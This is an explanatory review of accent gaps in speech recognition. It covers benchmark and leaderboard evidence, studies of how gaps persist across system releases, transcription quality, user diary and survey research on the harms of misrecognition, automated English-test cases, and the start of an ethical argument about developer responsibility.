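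| Accent of the voice | OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 | Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8 | 94.6 |
| Indian | 91.2 | 92.5 |
| Spanish | 89.6 | 91.2 |
| Mandarin | 88.1 | 89.8 |

Both models gave nearly twice as many wrong answers to the Mandarin-accented voices as to the American ones. The texts and speaking styles were the same, so vocabulary, grammar and background noise can't explain the difference. No audit of real speakers controls what people say and how they say it as completely.

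Because all the speech was synthetic, the Mandarin accent might exaggerate some features, leave out others, or contain faults that confuse a recogniser. The gap was slightly larger on OpenAI's model than on Google's, so it doesn't depend on using Google's voices with Google's own model, but both models could still be affected by the same faults.

Shamsaie and Modarressi therefore compared their synthetic voices with real recordings, using speech networks whose internal workings they could examine. The differences between groups were similar in both kinds of speech, with a correlation of 0.86. This makes the synthetic test more credible for ranking groups than for measuring the exact gap between them. They also regenerated clips that failed an automatic transcription check, which would have removed some of the hardest clips and may have narrowed the gap.

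### What the public rankings show

Developers pay most attention to the benchmarks they compete on. The main ranking on the Open ASR Leaderboard of Srivastav and colleagues uses public speech datasets. According to *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, North American and British English dominate these datasets. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that a system works well in Lagos or Nairobi.

The leaderboard has begun to test more accents. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) describes 11 private sets of recordings from American, Australian, British, Canadian and Indian speakers. The company, which hosts the leaderboard, keeps the recordings private so that developers can't train on them or tune their models to them. For the same reason, it publishes only one average for the American sets and one for all the others, so the error rate for Indian speakers isn't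 public. The main ranking excludes the private sets by default.

The two averages are also hard to compare. Three of the five American sets are conversations, but only two of the six non-American ones are. Imagine a recogniser with no accent gap at all, which gets 5% of words wrong in reading and 15% in conversation, whoever is speaking. Since each set counts equally, its averages would be

American: (2 × 5 + 3 × 15) ÷ 5 = 11.0%

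non-American: (4 × 5 + 2 × 15) ÷ 6 = 8.3%

The published averages could make speech recognition seem worse for Americans than it is, hiding a real gap of two or three points in their favour. Separate American and non-American figures for reading and for conversation would fix this without revealing the score for any single accent.

In *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*, Bezzam (2026) and the company Liva AI announced that the leaderboard had added Egyptian and Nigerian English on 6 November 2026. Nigerian English is an important addition because speech recognition systems have done badly on it in several earlier tests, from Google's voice searches in 2017 to the Edinburgh conversations in 2023.

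Word error rate can also hide differences that matter to users. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) reports results on 300 workplace recordings that contain phone numbers, file paths and other details that have to be exactly right. Whisper-large-v3 and Parakeet v3 both got about 10% of words wrong, but Whisper preserved 87.3% of the important details and Parakeet only 78.8%. Two accents with the same word error rate could differ in the same way, particularly if one of them merges sounds that distinguish names or numbers. Auditors would have to count errors in these details separately for each accent to detect such a difference.

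## Evidence from development practice: why the gaps last

Developers have known about accent gaps for years, and the training experiments show that developers can narrow them. The gaps may last because of how developers collect speech, which tests they use and which customers they want. If so, overall improvements in recognisers would mostly help speakers whose accents developers already collect and test, so the gaps should not shrink steadily as recognisers improve.

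### Sixteen systems in four years

Metzger and colleagues looked for a decline across 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025 by Mozilla, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University, Alibaba, NVIDIA and Google. They ran all 16 on recordings from four public collections. OpenSLR-83 contains accents from Britain and Ireland, while the Speech Accent Archive, L2-Arctic and ALLSSTAR contain mostly second-language speakers. The researchers split these collections into eight datasets, for example by separating scripted from unscripted speech. None of the developers had reported results on these datasets.

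In each dataset, the researchers compared the worst-served accent with a standard one, which was southern British English for OpenSLR-83 and mainstream US English for the rest. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers in OpenSLR-83, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

Metzger and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between a system's release date and the size of its gap. A correlation of −1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than all earlier ones. The decline was statistically significant on only two datasets, OpenSLR-83 (−0.75) and the scripted part of L2-Arctic (−0.60). Even on L2-Arctic, the system that did best on Vietnamese speakers had a gap of 10 points. On OpenSLR-83, the gap widened again over the last few releases, and the gap for the newest system, Meta's Omnilingual,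 was back at the four-year average.

The lack of a significant decline on the other six datasets is weaker evidence than it seems. With only 16 systems, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.5 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate decline. Four of the datasets also overlap, because they use the same ALLSSTAR speakers reading different texts.

Following the worst-served accent also inflates the gaps. In a dataset with 22 accents, the one with the highest error rate may rank worst partly by chance, especially if few people represent it. ALLSSTAR has 102 second-language speakers with 21 first languages, or about five per language. Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that reliably detecting a 10-point difference requires about 35 speakers per group, if the standard deviation among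 speakers is 15 points. The comparison for unscripted L2-Arctic is weaker still, because its only American speaker is one of the researchers. These problems affect the size of the gap more than its trend over time, since every system transcribed the same people.

### When a newer system does worse

Progress was uneven because some new systems were worse than older ones. Metzger and colleagues averaged the increases in error rate across every pair of systems in which the newer one did worse on an accent. The table gives the results in percentage points.

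| Dataset | Worst-served accent | Average increase for that accent | Average increase for the standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, scripted | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-Arctic, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR-83 | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
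| ALLSSTAR, first sentence list | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSSTAR, second sentence list | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The increase was larger for the worst-served accent in all eight datasets, and significantly larger in six. In one example, an early version of Whisper correctly transcribed "the salt shaker is empty" from a speaker of Nkore, a Ugandan language, but NVIDIA's Canary, released almost three years later, transcribed the same sentence as "the sword sheikah is empty".

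Some of this difference comes from measuring in percentage points, because the same proportional increase in errors adds more points to a higher starting error rate. If a new system makes 50% more errors on every accent, a 20% error rate rises by 10 points, while a 4% error rate rises by only 2.

The systems also had different purposes. The largest setback was a 65-point increase in error rate for Nkore speakers between the second version of Whisper and MMS, which Meta built to cover more than a thousand languages. Nkore speakers could keep using Whisper, so speech recognition as a whole did not get 65 points worse for them. The lowest error rate available to them at each date would be a better measure of progress. But the setbacks show that a developer can release a system that is far worse on some accents while its results on standard American English change much less.

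### Benchmarks reward the accents they contain

Metzger and colleagues think developers miss these setbacks because of what they test. Software engineers rerun old tests after every change to check that nothing has broken, and benchmarks can serve the same purpose for a recogniser. A developer who mainly wants to add languages can use a benchmark to check that English recognition has not got worse, but this only catches setbacks for the accents in the benchmark.

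Metzger and colleagues counted 61 benchmark evaluations in the developers' own reports on these systems. Only 12 used a dataset designed with accent diversity in mind, and four of the ten system families had no such evaluation. All of them were tested on mainstream US English, often in several settings, such as audiobooks, phone calls and lectures.

An average over a large benchmark can also hide worse results for a small group of speakers. VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament speeches, has about 1,800 transcribed hours, of which 29 are non-native English. If a test set had the same mix and a new recogniser's error rate on non-native English doubled from 20% to 40%, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points.

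*Language technology practitioners as language managers* (Markl and McNulty, 2022) also describes three American speech collections from the late 1980s and 1990s that researchers still used as benchmarks decades later, beyond their original purpose. Most of the 630 speakers in TIMIT worked for Texas Instruments in Dallas, which recorded them. Switchboard has phone calls between 543 strangers, and CallHome has calls between friends and relatives. The designers of all three included some regional variety, but TIMIT and Switchboard under-represent African American English. Markl and McNulty point out that a recogniser can fail on speech missing from a benchmark without lowering its score.

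Researchers have therefore measured which accents benchmarks contain, but they have only argued, not measured, that this choice affects the gaps. Some of the evidence is consistent with an effect, since neither MMS nor Omnilingual had an accent benchmark and both had large setbacks. However, both also had to cover more than a thousand languages, which alone could have caused the setbacks. Canary's developers did test on accented speech, but Canary still did worse than earlier versions of Whisper on some second-language accents. A direct test would have the same team develop a recogniser twice, once with accent benchmarks and once without.

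### Papers that treat one accent as no accent

Researchers' idea of normal speech may affect what they test. In *Speaking of accent*, Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024) examined 22 papers from leading journals and conferences, all from 2022, that mentioned accent or dialect in connection with speech recognition. Two people read each paper independently, then discussed it. They recorded whether it treated one accent as the default or some speakers as having no accent, and whether it considered the accents listeners are familiar with as well as speakers' own accents.

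Six of the 22 papers described some speakers as having no accent. Twenty assumed a default accent, but only three of these named it. Thirteen never mentioned a listener, and only one described the accent of anyone who labelled its recordings. Prinos and colleagues did not count how many papers called some accents harder than others, but they give examples that come close to doing so. One paper listed accent alongside background noise and overlapping speakers as a cause of worse captions. Another attributed a 64% error rate to its participants' accents.

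They argue against this with the linguists' point that everyone has an accent, and add that communication always involves a listener as well as a speaker. An engineer designs a radio receiver for a particular kind of transmitter, and does not call the signal defective if the receiver can't decode it. Similarly, people understand an accent well once they have had enough practice with it. So when a recogniser fails on an accent, the fault may be in its training rather than in the speech.

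This fits the listening experiment in which Glaswegians had no more trouble with Glaswegian than with southern English. Noise is a bad comparison for such an accent, because noise destroys information for every listener. The argument is less convincing for a merger, which removes information, or for second-language speakers who differ so much that experience with one helps little with the next. In those cases, it may be right to call an accent harder.

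Twenty-two papers are a small sample, and only eight of them were directly about improving speech recognition. But the wording is common elsewhere. Markl and Lai analysed 94 Interspeech papers from 2004 to 2022, found by searching for "accented". Of the 66 that used the word for a way of speaking rather than for stress or pitch, 37 were mainly about second-language speakers and only 15 about native varieties. Some described speech as "unaccented".

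Neither study links this wording to error rates. A team could call Scottish English "accented" and still collect a thousand hours of it. The more practical problem is that when a paper doesn't name its default accent, readers can't tell which speakers its results apply to. Prinos and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers always name the accents they work on.

### Developers as managers of language

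Markl and McNulty borrow the idea of language policy from sociolinguistics. A government manages language when it decides which one schools will teach. In their view, a speech recognition team does something similar when it chooses which speech to record and test, because those choices determine who can use the product. The team may have no written policy and may not even realise it has made a choice. For example, a team that trains on whatever speech its customers provide has in effect chosen its customers' accents.

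The sociologist Ruha Benjamin's 2019 book *Race After Technology* recounts a 2015 exchange at Apple. A member of the speech team asked a supervisor why the company was working on Singaporean English but not on African American English. The supervisor replied that Apple products were "for the premium market".

Markl and McNulty connect this story to Koenecke and colleagues' finding that Apple had the largest racial gap of the five companies tested. Apple's gap was the largest in percentage points, but its system was also the worst for white speakers, and the ratio between its error rates for the two groups was similar to the other companies'. The story is good evidence that somebody at Apple reasoned this way, but it doesn't show that this reasoning made Apple's gap worse than its competitors'.

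Commercial motives can't be the whole explanation. Mozilla's DeepSpeech was an open-source project that used recordings from volunteers, and it also did worse on African American English and Indian English than on mainstream American English. Volunteering takes free time, equipment and an interest in the project, so volunteers can be as unrepresentative as customers. Most contributors to the English collection did not report their accent, and the list of options did not include African American English.

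Markl and McNulty suggest treating speech collections as public infrastructure that communities help to design. The governments of Iceland, Estonia and Wales have supported speech technology for their national languages. Speakers of a regional or ethnic accent usually have no government of their own to do this.

### Training for the average speaker

Training that minimises the average error can sacrifice a small group's accuracy, as it did with the New Zealand speakers in the earlier example. If a group supplies 1% of the speech, halving its error rate from 20% to 10% lowers the average by 0.1 percentage points. Lowering everyone else's error rate by 0.1 points lowers the average by almost as much. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls this combination of good average accuracy and bad minority accuracy "representation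 disparity".

In *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, Amazon researchers Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on speech from the company's voice assistant. They didn't know the customers' backgrounds, so they used US ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to one census category. They chose the category with the worst recognition but did not name it. These 431 ZIP codes supplied 0.8% of the training speech and about 1% of the speech in a much larger sample of use, so their share of the training data roughly matched their share of the product's use.

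The group's error rate was 56% higher than the rate in other ZIP codes. Dheram and colleagues then raised the group's share of the training speech to 9%, using transcripts from a stronger recogniser. The gap narrowed to 46%, as the group's errors fell by 5% and everyone else's rose by 1.6%.

The gap fell further, to 38.5%, when the researchers kept the original training speech but gave the recogniser each recording's ZIP-code group. Making both changes left a gap of 40%. A group's share of the training speech affects its accuracy, but increasing that share more than tenfold removed less than a fifth of the gap. One reason may be that many people in these ZIP codes don't have the accent that causes the errors. A classifier labelled only 40% of the added recordings as typical of the group.

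Nobody outside Amazon can check how much of the gap comes from accent, because Dheram and colleagues did not name the census category. They did rule out large differences in background noise and in what people asked the assistant to do.

### Users who leave

A company that trains on its customers' speech may get less and less of it from the people it serves badly. If they give up on the product, the next version has fewer of their recordings to learn from and may do even worse, so more of them leave. Hashimoto and colleagues model this with a simple rule for each group:

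users next round = users now × the fraction who stay + new users

Suppose 1,000 new people from each of two groups try a product every month, and the fraction of a group's users who leave each month equals its error rate. The number of users in each group then settles at 1,000 divided by that rate, which is 10,000 users at a 10% error rate and 5,000 at 20%. The company gets twice as much speech from the first group, even though both groups try the product in equal numbers.

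Under some conditions, two groups that start out equal will become unequal. For example, a product might have a single setting that works best at −1 for group A and at +1 for group B. Each person's loss is the squared distance between the setting and their group's ideal, and the fraction of each group that stays is e^(−loss). While the groups are the same size, training sets it to 0, and both groups have a loss of 1.

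Suppose that group A grows to 51% of users. Training moves the setting to −0.02, which makes the product slightly better for A and slightly worse for B. If equal numbers of new users join each group, A's share rises to 51.1% in the next round and keeps growing. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that equality is unstable in this way whenever helping one group harms the other enough and users are sensitive enough to the harm.

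The company may not notice. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that average accuracy can improve while this happens, because the badly served group counts for less in the average as it shrinks. If a group with a 20% error rate makes up a fifth of users and everyone else has a 10% error rate, the average error rate is 12%. If the group shrinks to a twentieth of users and its error rate rises to 30%, the average falls to 11%.

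The evidence that real users behave this way comes from typing rather than speech. Hashimoto and colleagues had online workers copy tweets using autocomplete systems trained on different mixtures of African American and standard American English. The workers then gave 1,000 responses about whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used these responses to simulate what would happen over time, but did not observe anyone leaving. They also assigned the dialects to the workers at random.

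This feedback loop is plausible for speech recognition but unproven. It is probably weaker than in the example with one setting, because a large network can learn several accents with little conflict between them. In the Amazon experiments, helping one group raised the error rate for the others by only 1.6%. Many people also can't leave. A caller whose bank uses speech recognition has to keep using it, which gives the bank more recordings it could use. The loop is more likely to affect products that people choose for themselves, such as smart speakers and dictation apps.

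### Transcripts of unfamiliar speech

More recordings help less if the transcripts are wrong. Del Rio and colleagues at Rev.com write that accurately transcribed speech in non-standard accents is especially hard to find. Prinos and colleagues use this problem to question Koenecke and colleagues' conclusion that the racial gap probably comes from too little audio of Black speakers. If transcribers make more mistakes on those speakers, the recogniser will learn the mistakes along with the accent.

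*Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2026) measured transcribers' errors by testing American court reporters, whose certification requires 95% or 98% accuracy but doesn't cover non-standard dialects. According to a summary on the first author's website, Language Jones, the reporters got only 82.9% of words and 59.5% of whole sentences right in everyday African American English. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones. An employer would therefore do better to test transcribers on the dialect than to assume from their background that they understand it.

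Amazon has three people transcribe the same recording independently. In the ZIP codes with the worst recognition, all three disagreed on 26.2% of recordings, compared with 16.9% elsewhere. A fourth person settles these cases, so disagreement doesn't necessarily lead to errors in the final transcripts, but the transcripts for this group are probably still less accurate. That would also distort the measured gap, because a recogniser that gets a word right is marked wrong if the human transcript has the word wrong.

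In *Pseudo2Real*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of bad transcripts on a recogniser, though their transcripts were machine-generated. They fine-tuned Whisper-small on English speech from people with ten African first-language backgrounds, such as Igbo, Swahili and Zulu. The table gives the average word error rates.

| Training for the new accents | WER (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 54.9 |
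| Whisper's own transcripts | 47.2 |
| Whisper's own transcripts, without the least confident ones | 48.8 |
| Whisper's own transcripts, with a correction | 45.0 |
| Human transcripts | 41.0 |

The machine transcripts gave a little over half the benefit of the human ones. Removing the transcripts Whisper was least confident about did not help, which makes sense if Whisper repeats the same mistakes confidently. In an example with the smallest Whisper model, the original system transcribed "survived" as "as a vif", and the model trained on its output later transcribed "survives" as "is a vice".

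The correction uses other accents for which human transcripts exist. Lin and colleagues trained one model on those transcripts and another on machine transcripts of the same recordings, then subtracted the second model's parameters from the first's. The result represents what the machine transcripts got wrong:

corrected model = model for the new accents + λ × (model from human transcripts − model from machine transcripts)

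λ controls the strength of the correction. The correction reduced the average error rate by 2.2 points without human transcripts of the new accents, so the accents must share some mistakes.

These experiments show that consistent transcription errors carry over into the next recogniser, but not how much of any accent gap comes from human transcribers' errors. To find out, researchers could have people who know an accent correct the existing transcripts, then retrain the recogniser on the same recordings.

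### Do the gaps close as products grow?

Companies have been more optimistic. When the *Washington Post* reported that Alexa and Google Home did worse on some accents, Amazon replied that Alexa would improve as more people with various accents spoke to it. On this view, accent gaps are temporary, and more customers and larger training sets will close them.

Metzger and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. The correlation of −0.75 on OpenSLR-83 indicates a strong decline, even with the recent reversal. Their systems often have error rates close to zero on standard American speech, which leaves little room for improvement. If recognisers keep getting better, most of the remaining percentage-point gains must come from other accents, although the ratio between error rates could still grow.

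Newer systems also do well on many accents without a separate model for each. In the call-centre audit by Beck and colleagues, Whisper large-v3 made far fewer errors on Indian speakers than large-v2, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B did fairly well on all 14 accents. Metzger and colleagues did not test Qwen3-ASR, and the newest system they tested is a year old, so their results may understate recent progress.

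But growth helps an accent only if its speakers are among the new customers and the company transcribes and tests their speech properly. Google received millions of voice searches from Nigeria and Ghana, yet its error rate there was above 30% in 2017. Amazon had already trained its recogniser on hundreds of thousands of hours of speech when Dheram and colleagues found the 56% gap. They narrowed it by identifying the group with the worst results and changing the training for that group. Garg and colleagues did much the same for African American English at Google, where a large user base had not closed the gap either.

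## Interviews, surveys and cases: what misrecognition costs speakers

An audit counts wrong words, but it can't show how they affect the speaker. Playing the wrong song may only amuse a phone's owner, while reversing the meaning of a message may waste someone's afternoon. Researchers have to ask users about these effects, and few have done so. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on speech and language technology for speakers of African American English and similar American varieties. It classed 31 as technical work on machine learning and language processing, and only 11 as research on how people interact with computers.

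User studies are good evidence of the kinds of harm misrecognition causes and how much it matters to the people affected. They don't reliably measure how common the harm is, because researchers often recruit people who already have trouble with speech recognition. Users also can't identify the cause of an error, such as whether a phone called the wrong person because the acoustic model confused two vowels, the name was missing from the language model's training data, or traffic noise interfered.

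### Two weeks of diaries

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African Americans to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Participants recorded one-minute videos, answered questions soon after using a device, and recreated a bad experience on camera. The team included Google researchers, and all the participants used voice technology in at least one Google product.

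Errors made 23 of the 30 participants feel frustrated, 15 angry and 10 anxious. One man's phone called the wrong person, which led to an awkward conversation. A woman who dictated a message had to reread and correct so much of it that she might as well have typed it. Of the 30, 28 said they had changed the way they talked to get better results, and many of them resented having to.

Mengesha and colleagues chose the participants from 1,865 survey respondents and accepted only people who had experienced errors and believed that their way of speaking caused them, so the 28 out of 30 is not an estimate for African Americans in general. The study also had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that some problems, such as calls to the wrong contact, may be just as common for other users.

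People can also change their speech without changing their accent. Mengesha and colleagues cite an experiment in which people lengthened their vowels after a recogniser misunderstood them, and this lengthening is not a feature of any regional dialect. Some of their own participants may have done the same, while others described avoiding slang or dropping their dialect.

Participants disagreed about the role of race. Of the 28 who answered the question, 15 agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology doesn't understand people from their racial group, nine disagreed and four were neutral. Most blamed the technology for errors, often saying that its designers had not prepared it for accents or slang, and only five blamed the way they had spoken. These answers don't match the claim in the paper's discussion that participants attributed errors to their race rather than to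 the system.

### The same mistakes, different reactions

The diaries can't show whether Black users react more strongly to errors or just experience more of them. For *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) therefore gave Black and white Americans the same errors. They recruited 54 people from each group, all regular users of voice technology, and told them they were testing a new voice assistant over Zoom. In fact, a researcher, not a speech recogniser, listened to each request and played a prepared reply in a synthetic woman's voice.

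Half of each group got an assistant that failed on five of 14 requests. For example, it said it hadn't understood a question about the weather, and it played Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's. The other half got an assistant that failed only once. Afterwards, everyone filled in standard psychological questionnaires.

Black participants who experienced more errors were more self-conscious than those who experienced one. They also reported less positive emotion and lower self-esteem, both as individuals and as members of their social groups. They rated the assistant 4.46 on average, compared with 5.30 after a single error. Among white participants, additional errors made little difference on most measures. Their self-esteem also fell, but by less. Their average rating of the assistant was slightly higher with more errors (5.06 against 4.77), but that difference may be due to chance.

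Since the researchers scripted the errors and assigned them at random, neither the participants' accents nor the number of mistakes can explain why the two groups reacted differently. Two groups with the same error rate can therefore suffer different amounts of harm. If a developer closed the gap in error rates between Black and white speakers, the remaining errors might still upset Black users more.

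Wenzel and colleagues compare the errors to microaggressions, small everyday slights that can remind people of a stereotype about their group. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it against other explanations. Black participants may have reacted more strongly because they had put up with years of worse recognition, whether or not they thought of a stereotype. The questionnaires measured feelings immediately after a single session, so they can't show whether the effects last.

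The 35.7% failure rate in the worse condition was based on Koenecke and colleagues' finding that commercial systems got 35% of Black speakers' words wrong. But the share of words a system gets wrong can differ from the share of requests that fail. An assistant can miss the word "please" and still set the right timer, while a single wrong digit can make the timer useless. The experiment shows that errors affect the two groups differently, but it doesn't show how large the difference is at the failure rates people experience at home.

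A later interview study, *Designing for Harm Reduction* (Wenzel and Kaufman, 2024), covered longer experience with real devices. According to People of Color in Tech (2024), all 16 volunteers had experienced problems with voice assistants and described frustration, emotional harm and harm to their cultural identity. One woman pictured the harm as red sparks bursting out of her assistant.

### Repeating, slowing down and giving up

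The largest of these studies is *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026). Between July 2023 and August 2025, the researchers gave the same questionnaire to people in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson, either in interviews or online. They recruited 494 people and kept the 215 who had the right background and gave nearly complete answers. Most were Black, Creole, Caribbean, Hispanic or Native American, and all said they regularly used voice technology and spoke an underrepresented dialect.

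The table shows what respondents do when a recogniser fails to understand them. They could choose more than one answer. The Atlanta questionnaire lacked some of the options, so the percentages for those options cover only the other three places.

| Response | People asked | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat what they said | 215 | 82.8 |
| Stop using the technology | 215 | 49.8 |
| Imitate the assistant's way of speaking | 215 | 26.5 |
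| Ask another person to operate the device | 215 | 21.9 |
| Speak louder | 129 | 72.9 |
| Speak more slowly | 129 | 71.3 |
| Do the task by hand | 129 | 69.0 |
| Pronounce words more carefully | 129 | 66.7 |
| Change words or phrases | 129 | 59.7 |

Almost everyone who uses a voice assistant sometimes has to repeat a request, so the first figure means little without a comparison group. How often people have to repeat themselves would be more informative. Imitating the assistant is probably less common, and some participants described it in racial terms. One person on the Gulf Coast puts on a "white voice" for Siri when a request is urgent.

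Many of the 49.8% probably meant that they give up for the moment and type instead, although Liang and Wassink describe them as having completely stopped using speech recognition. The question was about coping with a failure, and everyone in the study was a regular user. The figure is therefore weak evidence for the feedback loop in which badly served users stop using the technology and so stop contributing recordings. Liang and Wassink also cite a 2022 study by Pospisil and colleagues, in which about 76% of people who found the effort and concerns excessive would never go back to voice assistants. That finding is closer to the behaviour in the feedback loop, but it isn't specifically about accents.

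In their open answers, some people blamed both the device and themselves. A Navajo speaker in Tucson felt that voice technology was not made for her community, yet always wondered what she was doing wrong when it failed. Someone in Atlanta wrote, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Self-blame was most common on the Gulf Coast, where people were also the most likely to accept the failures and keep using the technology.

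Other complaints had little to do with accent. One participant's phone called the wrong people because it didn't recognise names with Black cultural roots, and it had trouble with song titles with slang in them. More recordings of the accent might not fix this if those names and words are rare in the language model's training data.

Liang and Wassink contrast these experiences with what participants expected. More than 80% expected a recogniser to understand them at least three-quarters of the time. The study didn't measure how often recognisers did understand them, so it can't show how far the technology fell short.

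Three-quarters of the participants said they would provide voice samples to improve recognition, and only 6.6% refused. If that is typical, unwillingness to be recorded is probably not the main reason developers have too little speech from these communities. But agreeing in a questionnaire is easier than recording for hours, and one willing participant in Atlanta expected to be paid.

### Halcyon Lawrence's account

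Halcyon Lawrence, who studied speech technology at Towson University, grew up in Trinidad and Tobago and spoke Caribbean English. She described her experience in "Siri Disciplines", a chapter of *Your Computer Is on Fire* (Mullaney, Peters and colleagues, 2021). As Prinos and colleagues retell it, a navigation system understood her only when she imitated a white American accent. In Mother Jones' *Hey Siri—Why Don’t You Understand More People Like Me?*, she compared this pressure to the way colonial rulers had disciplined people's language.

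Halcyon Lawrence's colleague Mar Hicks writes in *Remembering Professor Halcyon Lawrence* that Lawrence could usually make herself understood to people who had trouble with her accent by speaking slowly and very clearly. This rarely worked as well with machines. A human listener also makes an effort and gets used to the speaker, which a device may not do. Many of the people Liang and Wassink surveyed also slow down or speak more clearly, but the survey didn't measure how often each strategy worked.

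Lawrence once went a year without correcting Amazon's Alexa when it misrecognized her speech. In Mozilla's *Lend Me Your Voice* (2023), a podcast episode, she recalled asking for a 5:30 alarm and waking up at 5:50, the time Alexa had set. She considered such errors minor and often funny, but she worried about the use of similar technology to transcribe court recordings and to detect aggression in prisons and schools.

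By 2023, recognition of Caribbean accents had improved so much that Lawrence had changed the focus of her research. She had once thought the answer was to include more accents, but a trip home made her less sure. Caribbean people had developed ways of speaking, such as Patois, partly to subvert colonial authority, and she wondered how much power they would give companies by handing over recordings of that speech. Lawrence died in October 2023, a few weeks after the interview. Her doubt is a reason to ask communities whether they want better recognition, and on what terms, before collecting their speech.

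The Mother Jones article also suggests that the assistant's own accent, and not just its recognition errors, may lead people to change theirs. Its writer noticed that she and her three-year-old daughter were pronouncing the names of Bollywood songs in an American accent for their Google Home. When she switched the device to an Indian English voice, it understood her no better, but her daughter stopped changing her English. This is only one family, but better recognition alone would not remove such an effect.

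### A visa and a nursing registration

Louise Kennedy, an Irish vet in Australia, is a native English speaker with two degrees. In 2017, she took the computer-scored Pearson Test of English to get permanent residency. The New Daily's *Automated English test for visa applicants fails native speakers* (2017) reports that she scored 74 out of 90 for speaking and needed 79. She blamed the software. Pearson, which runs the test, replied that the government required only 65 and that 74 was well within the range for a native speaker.

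The visa's points system reconciles the two accounts. According to SBS's *Irish vet fails oral English test for 'impossible' skilled visa application*, Kennedy needed 60 points and had 45 before the test. "Proficient" English was worth 10 points and "superior" English 20. Her score earned her 10, which brought her total to 55. Irish citizens did not have to take the test, but without it they got no points for their English.

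She had therefore missed the top grade by five marks, although some headlines implied that she had failed to prove she could speak English. Still, a system that rewards "superior English" can deny a native speaker a visa if native speakers often score below that grade. Pearson offered her a free second attempt five weeks later, but she worried that her current visa would run out first. She applied for a spousal visa instead, which cost 7,000 Australian dollars rather than 3,670.

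The New Daily also describes a Melbourne nursing student who was born in Singapore, had a degree in English and had once read the news on the radio there. She got the maximum of 90 for listening and for writing but 62 for speaking, eight points too few to register as a nurse. When the article appeared, she was waiting for the result of a review she had requested.

Both cases show how much can depend on a few marks from a machine, but the reports don't establish that the accent was to blame in either. The speaking tasks included describing a picture and summarising a lecture, so the candidates could have lost marks for what they said or for hesitating. Human examiners might also have given them the same scores. The immigration department said it knew of no other complaints about the voice recognition technology, but there could still have been other mistakes, since few candidates can tell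 why their score was low.

### Hearing the words and judging the speaker

A machine that scores speech can give someone an unfairly low mark in two ways. It may misrecognise the words, so that even a fair marker would be grading a garbled answer, or it may get every word right and still give a lower mark because of how the person sounds. Better speech recognition would fix only the first problem.

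Pearson said it had developed its automated scoring with 10,000 candidates from more than 120 language backgrounds, and that human raters had marked nearly 400,000 spoken responses. It argued that a machine is fairer than an examiner because tiredness, mood and a candidate's appearance don't affect it. This is a good argument about mistakes that vary between examiners, which tend to cancel out over many responses. But if most raters marked down the same accent, a system trained to predict their marks would learn to do so too, however well it recognised the words. The two Australian cases contain no evidence that Pearson's raters did this.

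Judgements based on tone of voice raise the same problem. Mother Jones cites a ProPublica investigation into "aggression detectors" in American schools. The detectors had classified children's voices as aggressive when the children were saying harmless things. Even a perfect transcript would not correct a detector that reacts to how a voice sounds.

AI models that take speech as input can also give less helpful answers to speakers with some accents. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compares such models' answers to six English accents and finds the largest difference in helpfulness in LFM2-Audio, whose answers scored 0.59 points higher for southern British voices than for Eastern European ones. In Qwen3-Omni, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring accents was 0.14 points. The answers were about equally polite for all accents, so a user who got worse advice would have had no obvious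 reason to suspect it.

Another AI model judged the answers, which weakens this evidence. When that judge instead picked the best and worst answers from small groups, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English, so the differences may be small or depend on how researchers measure them. Helpfulness scores alone also can't separate the two faults, since a model may give a worse answer because it misrecognized the question.

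Transcription errors can also affect how other people judge a speaker. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) used two versions of each video, one with a synthetic Hindi-accented voice and one with an American voice, and found that subtitle errors lowered viewers' ratings of both the speaker and the content. A more accurate recogniser would help here, since viewers are reacting to its mistakes.

Researchers could separate the two faults in a scoring system by having people with different accents read the same answers, then scoring each recording twice, once with the machine's transcript and once with a correct one. Suppose speakers of one accent average 80 marks with either transcript, while speakers of another average 70 with the machine's and 76 with the correct one. Transcription errors would then account for six of the ten marks between the groups. The other four would come from how the system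 scores the sound of their speech, and would remain even if it recognised every word.

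## The ethical argument: when is an accent gap the developer's failure?

A higher error rate for some accents does not by itself show that anybody has done wrong. Recognisers probably make more errors on people who whisper, too, and few would blame a developer for that. It takes a longer argument to hold the developer responsible:

1. *Harm*: The accent gap harms the speakers who get more errors.
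2. *Avoidability*: Somebody could prevent this harm at a reasonable cost.
3. *Control*: The developer controls what would prevent it, including the training speech, the design and the tests before release.
4. *Duty*: A developer who could stop a product from harming people at a reasonable cost, and doesn't, wrongs them.

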